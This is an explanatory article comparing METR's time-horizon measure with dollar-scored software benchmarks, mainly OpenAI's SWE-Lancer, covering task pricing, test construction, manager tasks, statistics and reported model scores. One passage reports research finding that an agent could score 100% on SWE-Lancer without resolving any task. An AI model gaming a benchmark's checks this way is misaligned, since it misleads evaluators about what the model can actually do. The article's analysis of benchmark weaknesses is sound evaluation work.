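# Freelance software benchmarks scored in dollars, compared with time horizons

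## Measuring software tasks in hours and in dollars

A software benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers give to AI systems to compare them. Each task comes with written instructions, usually some starting files (such as a codebase with a bug in it), and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The rule is often a program, such as a set of tests that the changed code must pass. The AI system works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, files and repeated turns. The scoring program then returns a pass or a fail.

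The simplest way to report a benchmark result is the percentage of tasks passed, but this counts a five-minute fix as much as a month of work. Researchers have two main ways to measure a task's size, which are how long a skilled person takes to do it and how much someone was paid to do it. The best-known benchmark scored in money is SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs worth about $1 million. Measuring in hours and measuring in dollars can lead to different conclusions about which AI system is better and how quickly such systems are taking over paid software work.

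### The time horizon

The measure in hours comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person takes three seconds to answer a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script that converts data between formats, when the conversion rules have to be inferred from examples, takes a person 56 minutes. Speeding up a financial backtesting tool with custom code for graphics processors takes eight hours.

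To get those figures, METR timed more than 800 attempts by professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. For most of the longer tasks, it offered bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. A task's length, or human completion time, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the nth root of the product of n times), which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. Where nobody succeeded, a researcher estimated the length. In METR's later suite of 228 tasks, 29% of the lengths are expert estimates, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data.

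When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix real issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better. An hour on this scale is therefore an hour of work by a competent person who is new to the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, compares that person to a new hire or a freelance contractor, so it is fairly natural to compare the scale with freelance jobs.

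Next, the AI system attempts every task, about eight times each in the original study. Some tasks have a continuous score, and for those METR sets a threshold based on human performance, so that every attempt ends up as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR estimates h and β for each AI system. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so h, the system's time horizon, is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The slope β determines how quickly the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

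For a system with a 50% horizon of two hours, take β as 0.6 and use base-2 logarithms, so that one unit is one doubling of task length. This β is roughly the average that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives for the original suite. With these values, the curve predicts success on 65% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks. The same two parameters give the horizon at any other success rate, as METR explained in a March 2026 note on its statistical model. Here the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

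An AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon a little over two hours, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

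The method also depends on success falling as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian note that the horizon is the inverse of the success curve, and that the inverse exists only if the curve keeps falling. In practice, a very shallow slope is nearly as bad as none. When METR tried the method on other benchmarks, it set aside any on which more than half of the models had a β below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than about 1.28. Questions about videos failed this test when the video's length was used as the task's length, because questions about longer videos were barely harder.

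Even where the curve fits well, the human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Time horizons therefore measure the rate of progress more reliably than the level of any one system.

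### Success rate and dollar share

Scoring in dollars takes much less machinery. For each task, let v be the payout, meaning the money that a client actually paid a person for the job, and let s be 1 if the AI system solves the task and 0 if it does not. With n tasks in the benchmark,

success rate = Σs / n

dollar share = Σ(v·s) / Σv

The numerator of the second fraction is the total pay attached to the jobs that the system completed. People say that a model "earned" this amount on a benchmark, although nobody pays for the model's work, since the client had already paid a human for the job.

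Some benchmarks use the same arithmetic with estimated prices instead of real payouts. The 1,115 tasks in *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), for example, are synthetic versions of freelance job postings, priced by a statistical model trained on jobs with known prices. In any dollar-scored benchmark, it is also worth checking how unevenly the money is spread across tasks. Here the median price is about $250 and the total is about $1.6 million, so the cheaper half of the tasks can account for no more than about 9% of the money.

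METR's method could in principle use dollars too. Nguyen and Fithian point out that any outside measurement of a task could replace human time in the curve, provided it predicts how hard the task is for an AI. With payout v in place of time t, the result would be the payout at which a system succeeds half the time. METR considered such a "task value horizon" for SWE-Lancer but advised against it because price had no significant relation to success for OpenAI's o1, the model it examined. It suggested tracking the share of the money earned, or an unweighted average, instead. In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa wrote that a job's price "should be a decent proxy for engineer-hours", and that he still did not know why it failed to predict success.

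### An example with ten jobs

Imagine a benchmark of ten jobs that paid $20,000 in all. Eight of them paid $250 each and take a skilled person 2 hours apiece. One paid $2,000 and takes 10 hours. The last paid $16,000 and takes 30 hours. Here is how three imaginary models would score:

| Jobs the model solves | Success rate | Dollar share | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight $250 jobs | 80% | 10% | Between 2 and 10 hours |
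| The eight $250 jobs and the $2,000 job | 90% | 20% | Between 10 and 30 hours |
| Only the $16,000 job | 10% | 80% | None that means anything |

The horizons in the top two rows are ranges because ten results are too few to narrow them further. A curve that drops steeply anywhere between 2 and 10 hours fits the model in the top row perfectly, which is why METR needs many tasks at closely spaced lengths. For the model that solves only the $16,000 job, success rises with length, so the fitted β would be negative. The curve would still cross 50%, but the crossing would mark the length above which the model succeeds, which is the reverse of a horizon.

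The model that solves the small jobs has eight times the success rate of the model that solves only the largest job, but one eighth of its dollar share. A company with a long queue of small bugs would want the first model, while a client facing the whole $20,000 bill would save more with the second. Dollar share depends heavily on a single job, however, since one lucky success on the $16,000 task adds 80 percentage points.

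Part of this disagreement is unrelated to money. The ten jobs take 56 hours in total, so if scores were based on hours instead of payouts, the model with the eight small jobs would score 29% and the model with the large one 54%, which already reverses their order. Prices widen the gap because the small jobs pay $125 per hour, the middle one $200 and the largest about $533. If every job paid the same hourly rate, the dollar share would equal the share of hours. Payouts add information beyond hours only to the extent that hourly pay varies from job to job.

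This is also why multiplying a task's hours by a standard wage is a poor substitute for using its payout. Kwa and colleagues priced human time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level engineer at Google, to compare the cost of AI with that of people. That is reasonable for their purpose, but at that rate the ten jobs would be worth about $8,000 instead of $20,000, and the dollar share would again equal the share of hours.

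### Reasons to prefer dollars, and reasons to prefer hours

The main attraction of payouts is that a market set them. A client with a real problem agreed to pay that much, and a person agreed to do the work for it, so the benchmark's designers do not have to judge how much a task matters or time anyone doing it. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes estimating human times from the performance of AI models, argues that measuring in hours requires a separate study of human workers for each benchmark, and that such studies cannot keep up with new benchmarks.

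Dollar values can also be added up, while time horizons can't. A thousand jobs at $100 each are $100,000 of work, and that total is meaningful to whoever pays for the work. METR uses "task" to mean a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split among many people, so it describes a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Payouts can be added up, so they relate directly to spending on labor. A dollar share is a fraction of a known wage bill, and researchers can build other measures from payouts, such as autoflation, the fall in the cost of a fixed set of projects as AI takes over some of them. It is hard to derive such measures from a time horizon. Kwa cautioned in his note for METR that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated, since a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways and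 need more human labor each time. A dollar share is also incomplete, because it records what the human cost but leaves out the cost of running the AI and the time someone spends checking its work.

The strongest argument for measuring in hours is probably that a dollar share stops at 100%, so once a model completes every job in the set, a better model cannot score higher. Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon partly to escape this problem. Models were reaching top scores on benchmarks faster and faster, and no common scale covered models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. A time horizon has no built-in maximum, and a system that could do at least half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite horizon by definition.

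Any set of tasks eventually becomes too easy to measure stronger models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and METR now labels measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. METR's November 2026 update adds longer tasks, including some that it estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks extend the scale without changing its unit. By contrast, adding expensive jobs to a dollar-scored benchmark raises the total that earnings are divided by, which changes the score of every model already tested.

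Even on an extended scale, equal increases in time horizon can represent unequal advances. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

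The other advantage of hours is that they can be compared across different sets of tasks. METR put nine existing benchmarks on a single axis, from competition mathematics to operating a computer by mouse and screen, and found that horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Dollar shares cannot be compared this way, because completing 40% of a set of jobs by value can reflect very different levels of capability depending on which jobs the set contains.

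## SWE-Lancer and how its jobs were priced

In February 2025, OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a benchmark to test whether language models could earn $1 million from freelance software work. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,400 jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, with real payouts totaling $1 million. Expensify, the company that paid for the jobs, gives the exact number as 1,488. Expensify makes an app for expenses and payments, and keeps the code for the app's front end (the part that runs on the user's device) public on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone can read a bug report there, along with the discussion of how to fix the bug and the price offered.

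The benchmark has two kinds of task. In a coding task, the model must change the code so that the app behaves as the job required. In a manager task, the model reads several freelancers' proposals for a job and must pick the one that the human manager picked.

The largest payout was $32,000, for a new feature. Sources differ on the smallest. Miserendino and colleagues mention $50 bug fixes, as does McKay in *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks*, but Expensify's own account starts the range at $250. Expensify once paid $50 to people who reported a bug, regardless of who fixed it. This might explain the lower figure, but that is a guess.

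### From a job post to a browser test

A job that Expensify posted in December 2024 is almost certainly too recent to be in the benchmark, but it is the same kind of work and shows how that work reaches a freelancer. In *Add report action for deleting expenses off of processing reports* (2024), garrettmknight explained that when an employee deleted an expense from a report awaiting approval, the expense disappeared without a trace, which confused approvers who had already seen it. A freelancer posted a proposal that restated the problem, identified the cause (the app kept no record of the deletion) and listed the changes needed. An Expensify engineer approved the plan with one correction and took on the back-end part, since that code is private.

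Nine days after the first report, Expensify advertised the job on Upwork for $250 and assigned a second freelancer as reviewer. The first freelancer's code was under review by January 9, 2025, and the fix reached users on January 29. Expensify then held the payment for a week in case the change broke something else. That week, the reviewer wrote steps for checking the fix by hand: create a workspace, turn on approvals, have an employee add some expenses and delete one, and confirm that a message about the deletion appears in the chat.

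SWE-Lancer uses automated end-to-end tests, which open the whole app in a browser, click and type as a user would, and check what appears. Most coding benchmarks use unit tests, which run a small piece of code and check its output. Expensify had little automated testing of its own, at least at first. In Frontside's *Paying Open Source Contributors with Puneet Lath*, a podcast recorded a few months into the freelance program, Expensify's director of research and development said that the company found manual testing more valuable. OpenAI therefore needed new tests, and Miserendino and colleagues report that experienced software engineers verified them three times.

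In Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a version of the benchmark that anyone can run, the model receives the job's title and description and a copy of the app's code that contains the problem. It can run commands, edit files and use a "user tool" that rebuilds the app, starts a server and operates the app through Playwright, a program for controlling web browsers. Each use takes three or four minutes. The scoring program later goes through the same sequence. The model earns the job's full price if its code passes and nothing if it fails.

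The freelancer who originally did the job had more information than the model. In the forum post *naterush's shortform*, naterush pointed out that the model doesn't see the comments under the job description. In the three jobs naterush sampled, those comments included design work on how to build the solution. About three quarters of the job pages had screenshots or videos, which the models couldn't view, and the user tool gave them only text logs of what happened in the browser. A model with better access to the same material would probably score higher without being any better at programming.

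Other features of the tasks make them easier than the original jobs. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, went through 20 to 30 tasks and found that OpenAI's researchers had put a bug back into a later version of the code rather than restoring the app to the state in which the freelancer had found it. The new bug was often much simpler than the old one. In one job, the app had checked postal codes from every country against a single pattern, and the real fix had to introduce separate patterns for different countries. According to the commenter, the benchmark's bug was just a comma added to the patterns for two countries. In another job, where a chat room wrongly appeared empty, the inserted code returned an empty list and included a comment marking this as intentional.

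If many tasks are like this, their prices were set for harder work than the model has to do. One anonymous reader's sample is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the examples are specific and the code is public, so others can check them. Another commenter replied that a newer version of the benchmark had reworded one of the giveaway comments, though the new wording still made the inserted bug obvious.

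Expensify presents end-to-end tests as harder to game than unit tests, but they still depend on the software around them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without resolving any tasks. In July 2025, OpenAI replaced the dataset with one that runs offline, because the internet connection had been a main cause of variation in scores.

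### The first results

The best model in OpenAI's original tests was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by its competitor Anthropic, which earned $403,000 of the possible $1 million. Many later accounts put success rates next to this figure. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), for example, reports that the model passed 26.2% of coding tasks and 44.9% of manager tasks, "which translates to" $403,000. Those rates actually belong to the Diamond set, the part of the benchmark that OpenAI made public, which was worth $500,800 at release. On that set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about $208,000. A results line that one Hacker News commenter copied from OpenAI's paper gives the amount for coding tasks, and the amount for manager tasks follows by subtraction:

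| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Diamond set at release | Success rate | Earned | Available | Dollar share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 26.2% | $58,000 | $236,000 | 24.5% |
| Manager tasks | 44.9% | about $150,000 | about $265,000 | about 57% |

The model's share of the available dollars was slightly lower than its share of tasks solved when it had to write code, but much higher when it had to choose a proposal. Choosing proposals accounted for nearly three quarters of its earnings on this set.

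OpenAI's own models did worse at coding. GPT-4o passed 8.0% of the public coding tasks and 37.0% of the manager tasks. Hacker News commenters quoted coding scores of 16.5% at high effort and 9.3% at low effort for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. With seven attempts at each task, o1 solved 48.5% at least once. These models were current in early 2025, and newer ones have long since surpassed their scores.

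### The public set as people run it now

The updated Diamond set has 198 coding tasks and 265 manager tasks. Inspect Evals excluded three of the coding tasks after finding problems with them, leaving 195 coding tasks and 460 tasks in all. Its software reports the percentage of tasks completed correctly and the sum of those tasks' prices, called "Money Total".

Money Total is the numerator of the dollar share, reported without dividing by the value of all the tasks. Removing a task lowers the highest total a model can reach, so $150,000 on one version of the set isn't quite the same result as $150,000 on another. The total also depends on the number of attempts. Inspect Evals gives each model one try per task by default, but a user can allow more, and the model then gets credit if any try succeeds. Going by o1's results, seven tries can nearly triple a model's success rate. An actual client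 would have to work out which of the seven versions was the good one, and the total deducts nothing for that work.

Small runs of the benchmark are also noisy. When Inspect Evals ran GPT-4o on 100 of the manager tasks, the model got 46% right, compared with 37% in OpenAI's original results. With 100 tasks, chance produces a typical error of about 5 percentage points, so the 9-point gap could come from chance, changes to the dataset, or both.

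### Full pay for choosing a proposal

A model that makes the right choice in a manager task earns the full price of the job, although it writes no code. These tasks account for more than half of the public set's money. In the current set they are worth about $264,500, based on the percentages and earnings reported in *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026). That paper describes a small model trained to choose between proposals and tested on SWE-Lancer.

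This rule has some merit. Paying someone to carry out a bad plan can waste the whole fee, so the fee is a rough measure of how much depends on the choice. Expensify also pays people for this kind of judgment. In the job about deleted expenses, the reviewer received $250, the same amount Expensify had advertised for the fix.

But the reviewer did much more for that $250 than pick a proposal, and in that job there was only one full proposal to consider. The work included reviewing the code, filling in a checklist and writing the test steps. Under its rules, Expensify also halved the fees of both the reviewer and the author if the change broke something. Equal fees may also be limited to small jobs. Expensify probably didn't pay a reviewer an extra $32,000 for its most expensive feature, but a manager task made from that job would credit a model with the full $32,000.

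Guessing can also earn money on manager tasks. A model that picks at random among k proposals is right one time in k, whereas random changes to a codebase practically never fix a bug. Tan and colleagues followed SWE-Lancer's method to collect 2,852 jobs with public bounties, which had an average of 2.63 complete proposals each. Random picks from that collection would be right at least 38% of the time. SWE-Lancer's own manager tasks may offer more proposals, which would make guessing less successful. Still, the guessing rate is a reason to doubt Expensify's interpretation of the first results, which was that AI might join software teams as an adviser before it joined as a coder. GPT-4o scored 37% on manager tasks and 8% on coding tasks, but random guessing would also score higher on manager tasks.

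Another worry is that the human manager's choice may not be the right answer. Tan and colleagues studied 339 of their jobs by hand to see why maintainers (the people in charge of a codebase) chose one proposal over another. In 43% of cases the main reason was risk and safety, such as preferring a small change that was easy to verify. In 29% it was how deeply the proposal dealt with the cause, and in 16% it was how easy the code would be to maintain. So the choices usually had reasons that a model could learn, although in 14 jobs the maintainer broke a tie by how quickly someone could deliver. In 273 of the 339 jobs, people kept clarifying or changing the plan through discussion, so settling on the final plan involved more than choosing a proposal.

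Tan and colleagues also compared their own small model with OpenAI's GPT-5 as managers. The small model picked the maintainer's proposal in 53% of SWE-Lancer's manager tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 44%. Each model then managed a team of AI agents on SWE-Lancer's coding tasks. Some agents wrote proposals, the manager selected and refined one, and another agent wrote the code. The teams solved 55.6% of tasks with either manager, about 7 percentage points more than a coding agent working without a proposal. The model that agreed with human managers more often therefore didn't produce more working code. This is only indirect evidence about choosing between human proposals, because the proposals came from AI models and the manager could rewrite them.

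Adding the two kinds of earnings would be hard to defend if the sum is meant to show how much paid work a model could do.

A manager task's price is more useful as a weight for the stakes of the decision, and a separate total for coding tasks measures labor better.

### How Expensify arrived at its prices

SWE-Lancer's payouts set it apart from other coding benchmarks. Raykar (2025), in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, found much to criticize in such benchmarks but liked that this one "directly maps the work to economic value". How well it does so depends on how Expensify set the payouts.

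In the early months, Lath described the offers as "$500 or $1,000 or whatever it is depending on the bug". Expensify also tried hiring two people for the same job, paying them both and using the better code, but dropped this because it created odd incentives. Some freelancers sent in code that was nothing like what the company expected, so Expensify began asking for a written proposal before any code. These proposals are the raw material for the manager tasks.

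Prices for bug fixes then settled at a lower standard rate of $250. By August 2021 a contributor was using a $250 job as the typical example. Expensify's list of open jobs from May 2024 gives prices for only two, a bug in a chat room's posting rules and a new feature marked "CRITICAL", and both paid $250. Roumy's *The Expensify Bot Trap*, an account by a would-be contributor, gives the same rate for bug fixes. A fix that would have paid $1,000 in the program's first months might therefore have paid $250 later.

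It is harder to trace how Expensify priced larger jobs such as the $32,000 feature, or how often it raised an offer that nobody had taken. Its job pages have a field called "Last Price Increase", which suggests that raises were possible. In the deleted-expenses job, that field holds the date the $250 offer appeared. A record of raises would be valuable because if nobody took a job at $250 but someone took it at $1,000, we would learn something about the work that we can't learn from a standard fee.

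### What a payout measures

At least five things could make one job pay more than another: the hours it takes, the scarcity of the skills it needs, its urgency to the client, the risk that the freelancer won't get paid, and the value of the result to the client. Some of these are much easier than others to separate using Expensify's records.

Hours matter most for a comparison with time horizons, and Expensify didn't have them. In *Cap Software* (2021), Beamanator asked freelancers to enter the hours they had spent on each project, which the company wanted for a research and development tax break. Several replied that they had never tracked their time on fixed-price jobs. One suggested treating a $250 job as, say, ten hours of work. Another asked why Expensify needed hours if it was only going to multiply them by a rate to get a cost. After an internal discussion, Expensify concluded that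 it only needed total dollars per project, which it could look up itself.

A standard fee also makes it impossible to infer a job's length from its price. At $250, a two-hour fix pays $125 an hour and a twenty-hour fix pays $12.50. Hourly pay could therefore vary enormously just because jobs differ in length, although freelancers can limit the spread somewhat by turning down jobs they notice are too long for the money. The standard fee may partly explain why METR found no significant relation between price and o1's success on SWE-Lancer, since price can't predict differences in success among jobs with the same price.

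A pay premium for scarce skills is no easier to identify. Lath said that Expensify expected contributors to have some experience with mobile apps or React Native, the toolkit in which the company was rebuilding its app, and required them to test their changes on every platform. This applied to small jobs as well as large ones. Contributors came from many countries, and some were just starting their careers, but the advertised fee was the same whoever took the job. Identifying a premium would require similar jobs that needed different expertise, and a single front-end codebase has few of those.

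Urgency is the only item on the list that had an explicit price. Expensify used to pay contributors a 50% bonus for code it accepted within three business days and deduct 50% for code that took more than six. A $250 job could therefore pay $375, $250 or $125 depending only on speed, and Expensify ended the contract if the freelancer submitted nothing within 12 business days. The advertised prices depended less on urgency, since the feature marked "CRITICAL" in May 2024 paid no more than the ordinary bug.

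Under the schedule, a freelancer's final pay could be 50% above or below the job's advertised price. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Inspect Evals' description specifies which of the two amounts the benchmark's price field contains.

Freelancers ran a substantial risk of not getting paid. Expensify's *Freelance Opportunities* page promises payment for "any accepted work", and its rules guaranteed money only to people who proposed a solution and got hired for that job. Time spent investigating a bug for a losing proposal earned nothing. If three freelancers with equal chances each write a proposal for a $250 job, the average return is about $83 per proposal, and the winner still has to write the code. Roumy lost three days by writing five fixes without first being assigned to the jobs. An automated check closed all five, most likely without anyone looking at the code. Even a freelancer who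 got the job had to wait at least a week after release for the money, according to the contributor guide in Mintlify's *Getting started*, and lost half of it for each new bug the change introduced.

This risk can be partly measured by counting the losing proposals for each job, which are public. According to the rules, "issues with higher rewards come with higher risk factors". A model taking the benchmark has no competitors for a job and gets the full price if its code passes, so some of the money it "earns" is compensation for a risk it doesn't bear.

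Price is weakest as a measure of a job's value to the client. Expensify presumably thought each job was worth at least what it paid, but it may have been worth much more. For the deleted-expenses fix, the company paid a reviewer $250 on top of the advertised $250, and it also used the time of the engineer who built the back end and the staff who managed the job. While the job was under way, an Expensify employee reported that a customer kept seeing expenses disappear. Keeping that customer may have been worth far more than $250, but the fee was the same as for a bug that hardly anyone noticed. Lath also described outside contributors as a way to get small fixes and polish done while employees built new features, so the company would otherwise have put off much of the program's work.

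Company policy mostly determines the payout for ordinary bug fixes. Prices above $250 probably reflect bigger or more difficult jobs, since Expensify had no obvious reason to offer thousands of dollars for a quick change. But without hours worked, records of price increases or comparable jobs elsewhere, there is no way to tell how much of a $4,000 payout is for time, skill or risk.

### One client and a few large jobs

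All of these prices come from a single buyer, Expensify. On much of Upwork, freelancers can compete on price, but Expensify set its fee and freelancers competed on their proposals. The only market test of the fee was whether anyone accepted it. Another company might have paid twice as much for the same fix or given it to an employee, and readers couldn't tell this from the benchmark.

SWE-Lancer's jobs also cover a narrow range of work. Mishra (2025), in *OpenAI's SWE-Lancer Benchmark*, lists the benchmark's reliance on Upwork and Expensify's repository as a limitation, and notes that it includes little infrastructure engineering, meaning work on the servers and systems that software runs on. A Hacker News commenter similarly noted that the jobs use only JavaScript and its relative TypeScript, mostly for front-end work.

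Expensify's jobs are also unusually well suited to outsiders. The company wrote up each one in detail so that a stranger could start on it, and naterush found employees asking on the job pages whether a problem was "well-contained enough" to offer to contractors. Problems that weren't stayed inside the company. SWE-Lancer's $1 million total therefore covers only the work that Expensify found easiest to hand over, and a model that completed every task would have shown that it could do that part of the company's work.

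The benchmark's money is unevenly spread across its jobs. If all 1,488 had paid the standard $250, they would have come to $372,000, so jobs that paid more must account for at least 63% of the $1 million total. The $32,000 feature paid as much as 128 standard bug fixes. Completing it raises a model's dollar share by 3.2 percentage points and its success rate by less than 0.07 points.

This makes a dollar share noisier than the number of tasks suggests. Suppose that a model has the same chance p of completing each job, independently of the others, and let w be a job's share of the total money. The variance of the dollar share is then

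p(1 − p) · Σw²

With n equally priced jobs, Σw² is 1/n, so 1/Σw² can serve as an effective number of jobs. In the earlier example, where one of ten jobs paid $16,000 of the $20,000, the effective number is about 1.5. SWE-Lancer has 1,488 jobs, but the $32,000 feature would reduce the effective number to about 600 even if all the other jobs were priced equally. Since their prices range from $250 or less into the thousands, the true figure must be lower.

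Tan and colleagues' results on the manager tasks show how much a model's share of correct choices can differ from its share of the money. GPT-5 chose correctly in 44.15% of the tasks (117) but earned only 37.75% of the money ($99,875), while their own model chose correctly in 53.21% (141) and earned 57.75% ($152,750). Their model earned $52,875 more with 24 more correct choices, or about $2,200 per extra choice, when the average manager task is worth about $1,000. It may be better at judging expensive jobs, or it may have happened to get a few large ones right. Distinguishing the two would require the results for each job, to see how much of the gap remains without the largest ones.

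## SWE-Lancer scores beside time horizons, 2024 to 2026

For about a year after releasing SWE-Lancer, OpenAI included it among the benchmarks in its announcements of new models. Those later scores cover only coding tasks and leave out the credit for choosing proposals. METR measured the time horizons of many of the same models during this period, but OpenAI changed how it reported SWE-Lancer scores partway through, which makes the two records harder to compare.

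### From dollars to percentages

| Reported | Model | Reasoning effort | Result on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4o | – | 8.0% |
| August 2025 | GPT-4.1 | – | $34,000 |
| August 2025 | o3 | High | $86,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High | $112,000 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex | High | 66.3% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Extra high | 79.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 | High | 69.7% |
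| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 74.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Extra high | 76.0% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Extra high | 81.4% |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, and the Codex models are versions OpenAI trained for coding. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) gives the dollar figures, and The Decoder reported the November scores. GPT-4o's score dates from the benchmark's release. The other scores are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) and *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026).

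OpenAI didn't specify whether the later percentages are success rates or dollar shares, but there is some evidence that they are success rates. In December 2025, OpenAI noted that it had left out 40 of the 237 coding tasks because they did not run on its infrastructure, which leaves 197. If a model tries each task once, its success rate must be a whole number divided by 197. Only one of the six percentages since November 2025 fits (74.6% is 147 tasks), but all six fit an average over three attempts at each task. For instance, 81.4% is 481 successes in 591 attempts. Six random percentages would all fit three attempts about 4% of the time, or somewhat more often given that we checked one and two attempts per task first.

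OpenAI also printed these figures without dollar signs, in tables of ordinary success rates. They are very probably success rates too. If so, published scores are no longer weighted by task value, and OpenAI last published SWE-Lancer scores in dollars in August 2025.

A model that solved 81.4% of the 237 coding tasks, or 193 of them, would have earned between 20% and 95% of the $236,000 they were worth at release. These rough limits assume that no task paid less than $250, the lowest price in Expensify's account. The model would earn $48,250, or 20%, if every task it solved paid $250, and 95% if the 44 tasks it failed each paid $250. Exact limits would require the price of every task, and the real range is probably much narrower. In the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dollar share on coding tasks was within two percentage points of its success rate.

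The 40 missing tasks add further uncertainty. A model that scored 81.4% on 197 tasks would score 68% on all 237 if it failed the missing ones, and 85% if it solved them. OpenAI mentioned the omission only in December, but it repeated GPT-5.2's 74.6% unchanged in February, so it presumably used the same tasks that month.

The 81.4% from February 5, 2026 appears to be OpenAI's last published SWE-Lancer score. When OpenAI launched its next generation of models later that year, its *GPT-6 Astra* highlighted other tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierMath.

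### METR's estimates for the same models

GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian. By 2025, METR's figures were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, as listed in the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025). At an 80% success rate, their horizons were only 20 and 25 minutes. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

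METR added GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its time horizon chart in February 2026. On March 3, it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so figures quoted for those two models before then may be out of date. METR's list of updates up to May 2026 doesn't include GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1-Codex or GPT-5.2-Codex, so those four models have SWE-Lancer scores but no time horizons to compare them with.

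The time horizon has been doubling faster since METR first measured it. Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR thought the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. The headline figure was seven months, though some news reports now give four as the original finding. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and a four-month doubling time by 8. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*).

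METR's newest estimates are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This is consistent with the earlier measurements. Going from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours takes 4.1 doublings, and the update came out about 15.5 months after GPT-5, so the doubling time is 3.7 months or slightly less. This check is rough because METR changed its task suite in between.

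METR's update also included more open-ended work, on which models did worse. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The horizon trend and SWE-Lancer's coding scores both cover work that a program can check.

### Putting a capped score on the same scale

Because only the success rate has a ceiling, comparing percentage points with hours makes little sense. METR's logistic curve offers a way to convert one to the other. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the curve can be written as

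log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

where h is the horizon, t is the human completion time of the task and β is the slope. The left side is the log-odds, using the natural logarithm. For a task of fixed length, t stays the same, so each doubling of h adds β to the log-odds.

With METR's average slope of about 0.6, one doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success by 1.82. A model at 8% would rise to 14%, one at 50% to 65%, one at 81% to 89% and one at 95% to 97%. The same doubling therefore adds between 2 and 15 percentage points, depending on the starting score. A benchmark's scores can level off while horizons keep growing at a steady rate. For example, four more doublings would raise a score of 81.4% only to 98%.

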